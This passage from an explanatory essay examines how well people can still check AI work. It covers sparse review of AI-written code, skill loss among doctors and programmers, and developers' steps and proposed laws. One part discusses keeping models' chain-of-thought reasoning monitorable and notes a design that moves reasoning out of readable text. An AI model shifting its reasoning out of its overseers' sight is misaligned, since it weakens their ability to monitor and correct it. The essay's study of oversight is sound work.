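Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, also give AI-written changes little review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that when there was one, an AI usually did most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made jointly by a person and an AI got no explicit review before they were closed. Contributors with little stake in the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Some of these changes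 may have been trivial, but an outsider's work normally deserves more scrutiny than an insider's.

AI developers face the same problem with their own code. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also found that people wrote fewer review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects as the amount of code increased. This evidence suggests that people at these companies would struggle to check everything themselves even if they wanted to, though it doesn't show how many errors get through.

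### Whether people lose the skill

People who seldom work without an AI may also become worse at noticing its mistakes. Bauer gives a formula for how much practice they need to keep this skill:

h = γ / (φπ + γ).

Here h is the share of cases that people must work through instead of simply approving, π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how quickly people learn from the failures they meet, and γ is how quickly unused skill fades. At this value of h, the skill gained, hφπ, equals the skill lost, (1 − h)γ.

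For radiology, Bauer sets π at 0.10, φ at 0.40 and γ at 0.45, so radiologists would have to work through 92% of cases. If the AI's failure rate fell to 1%, the share would rise to 99%. Bauer calls this the "reliability paradox", because people have to do more work to stay able to check a more reliable AI.

The paradox depends on people learning only from the AI's failures. Radiologists can also learn by reading a scan and later finding out they were right. If every case they worked through taught them as much as a failure does, the formula would become γ/(φ + γ), and they would need to work through 53% of cases however reliable the AI was. A hospital could also train its staff on old cases in which an AI had failed. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, chose many of the values by judgment, so 92% is an illustration rather than an estimate.

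The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out possible growths. The doctors still did some examinations without it. They found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

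The comparison covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 before. It wasn't a randomized test of exposure to AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Zhou notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel or explain in detail how they selected the patients. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but that should have raised detection, so it can't explain the fall. Bauer adds that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the decline, and that a correction to the paper has restored a variable missing from its analysis.

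A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

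Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would be more reassuring about a doctor who goes back to working alone than about one who keeps using the AI and has to notice what it misses. The studies also used different AIs and counted different growths. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

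*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence beyond the Polish study. Neither that study nor the Norwegian one measured how often doctors caught the AI's mistakes. A doctor could become worse at working alone and still find more growths with the AI's help. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it.

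For programmers, *Comprehension Audits* cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which people learned a new software library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging the code. Reviewers need these skills, which the participants had failed to gain rather than lost. The risk may therefore be greater for people who learn their profession with AI than for those who already know it.

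### What developers have done

Some developers already take steps to keep their models' reasoning readable. Google, as described earlier, doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and OpenAI has released some of its monitorability tests for others to use. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies, recommends that developers publish monitorability scores, avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice", and prefer designs that need written reasoning for long problems. It also suggests that a developer might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

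These are recommendations, and the brief qualifies two of the most important ones with "all else equal." In a competitive market, all else is seldom equal. A design that reasons internally is tempting because it might be cheaper or more capable, and the brief warns that "technical and commercial pressures" could end this way of seeing a model's reasoning. If the press report about Astra is accurate, OpenAI has already chosen a design that moves some reasoning out of the text. The brief doesn't estimate how much capability developers would lose by following its norms or provide any way to enforce them.

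Anthropic has gone further on outside scrutiny. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. They could learn things about a model's checkability that customers can't, but customers benefit only if the findings reach them.

Amodei believes voluntary steps can start a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then nearly always become more interested in those practices. In the payoff model, this would make t smaller, because a developer that lost some customers would gain staff. The evidence is Amodei's own account, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

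Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. But *Comprehension Audits* points out that neither company has said at what level it would slow down, and that none of the figures measures whether staff understand the work they approve.

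### What they propose, and what the law requires

Amodei's November 2026 essay outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes a report by Axios, says the plan includes a 60- to 90-day wait before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

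At Epoch's rate, such a wait sets a developer back about as much as multiplying its computing costs by 1.5 to 1.9. Since the law would set all American developers back together, none would lose customers to another by complying, as one could by keeping a voluntary pledge. The law wouldn't bind developers abroad, which is one reason Amodei also wants coordination with China. The proposals are mainly about dangerous capabilities and loss of control, so they would help the people who oversee advanced AI more than an office worker checking a chatbot's summary.

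David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. The concern has some merit, since a compliance cost of $20 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 20% at one that earns $100 million. A law could exempt small developers, however. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning that race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Both objections are about who writes the rules and who gains from them, and neither shows that competition would protect checkability without rules.

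*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. Europe has already chosen strict liability, under rules that take effect on December 9, 2026. In the payoff model, liability adds to the cost of selling an uncheckable product. With the numbers in the table, an extra cost of more than 1 would lead both developers to choose checkability. Liability doesn't require a regulator to decide in advance how checkable a product must be. But, as in Bauer's example, it works only to the extent that victims can prove what went wrong and the developer can pay.

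In the United States, most of this remains a proposal. In an earlier essay, Amodei lists transparency laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. But Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

*Comprehension Audits* proposes a remedy for thin review. An independent auditor would pick a piece of AI-written research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work that depends on that piece would stop until they could. Because auditors would look at only a sample, the method could work even when nobody has time to review everything. It would also give staff a reason to keep up their skills. But it would slow down any company that adopted it alone, so it faces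 the same competitive pressure as checkability. According to the paper, no known published safety regime for advanced AI makes this kind of understanding a condition for continuing development.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring checkability for ordinary users. It requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. The duty was due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. *Comprehension Audits* notes that Article 14 doesn't clearly specify how much the overseers must understand. Regulators could make the duty more concrete by asking developers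 to measure how many of a system's errors its intended users catch.
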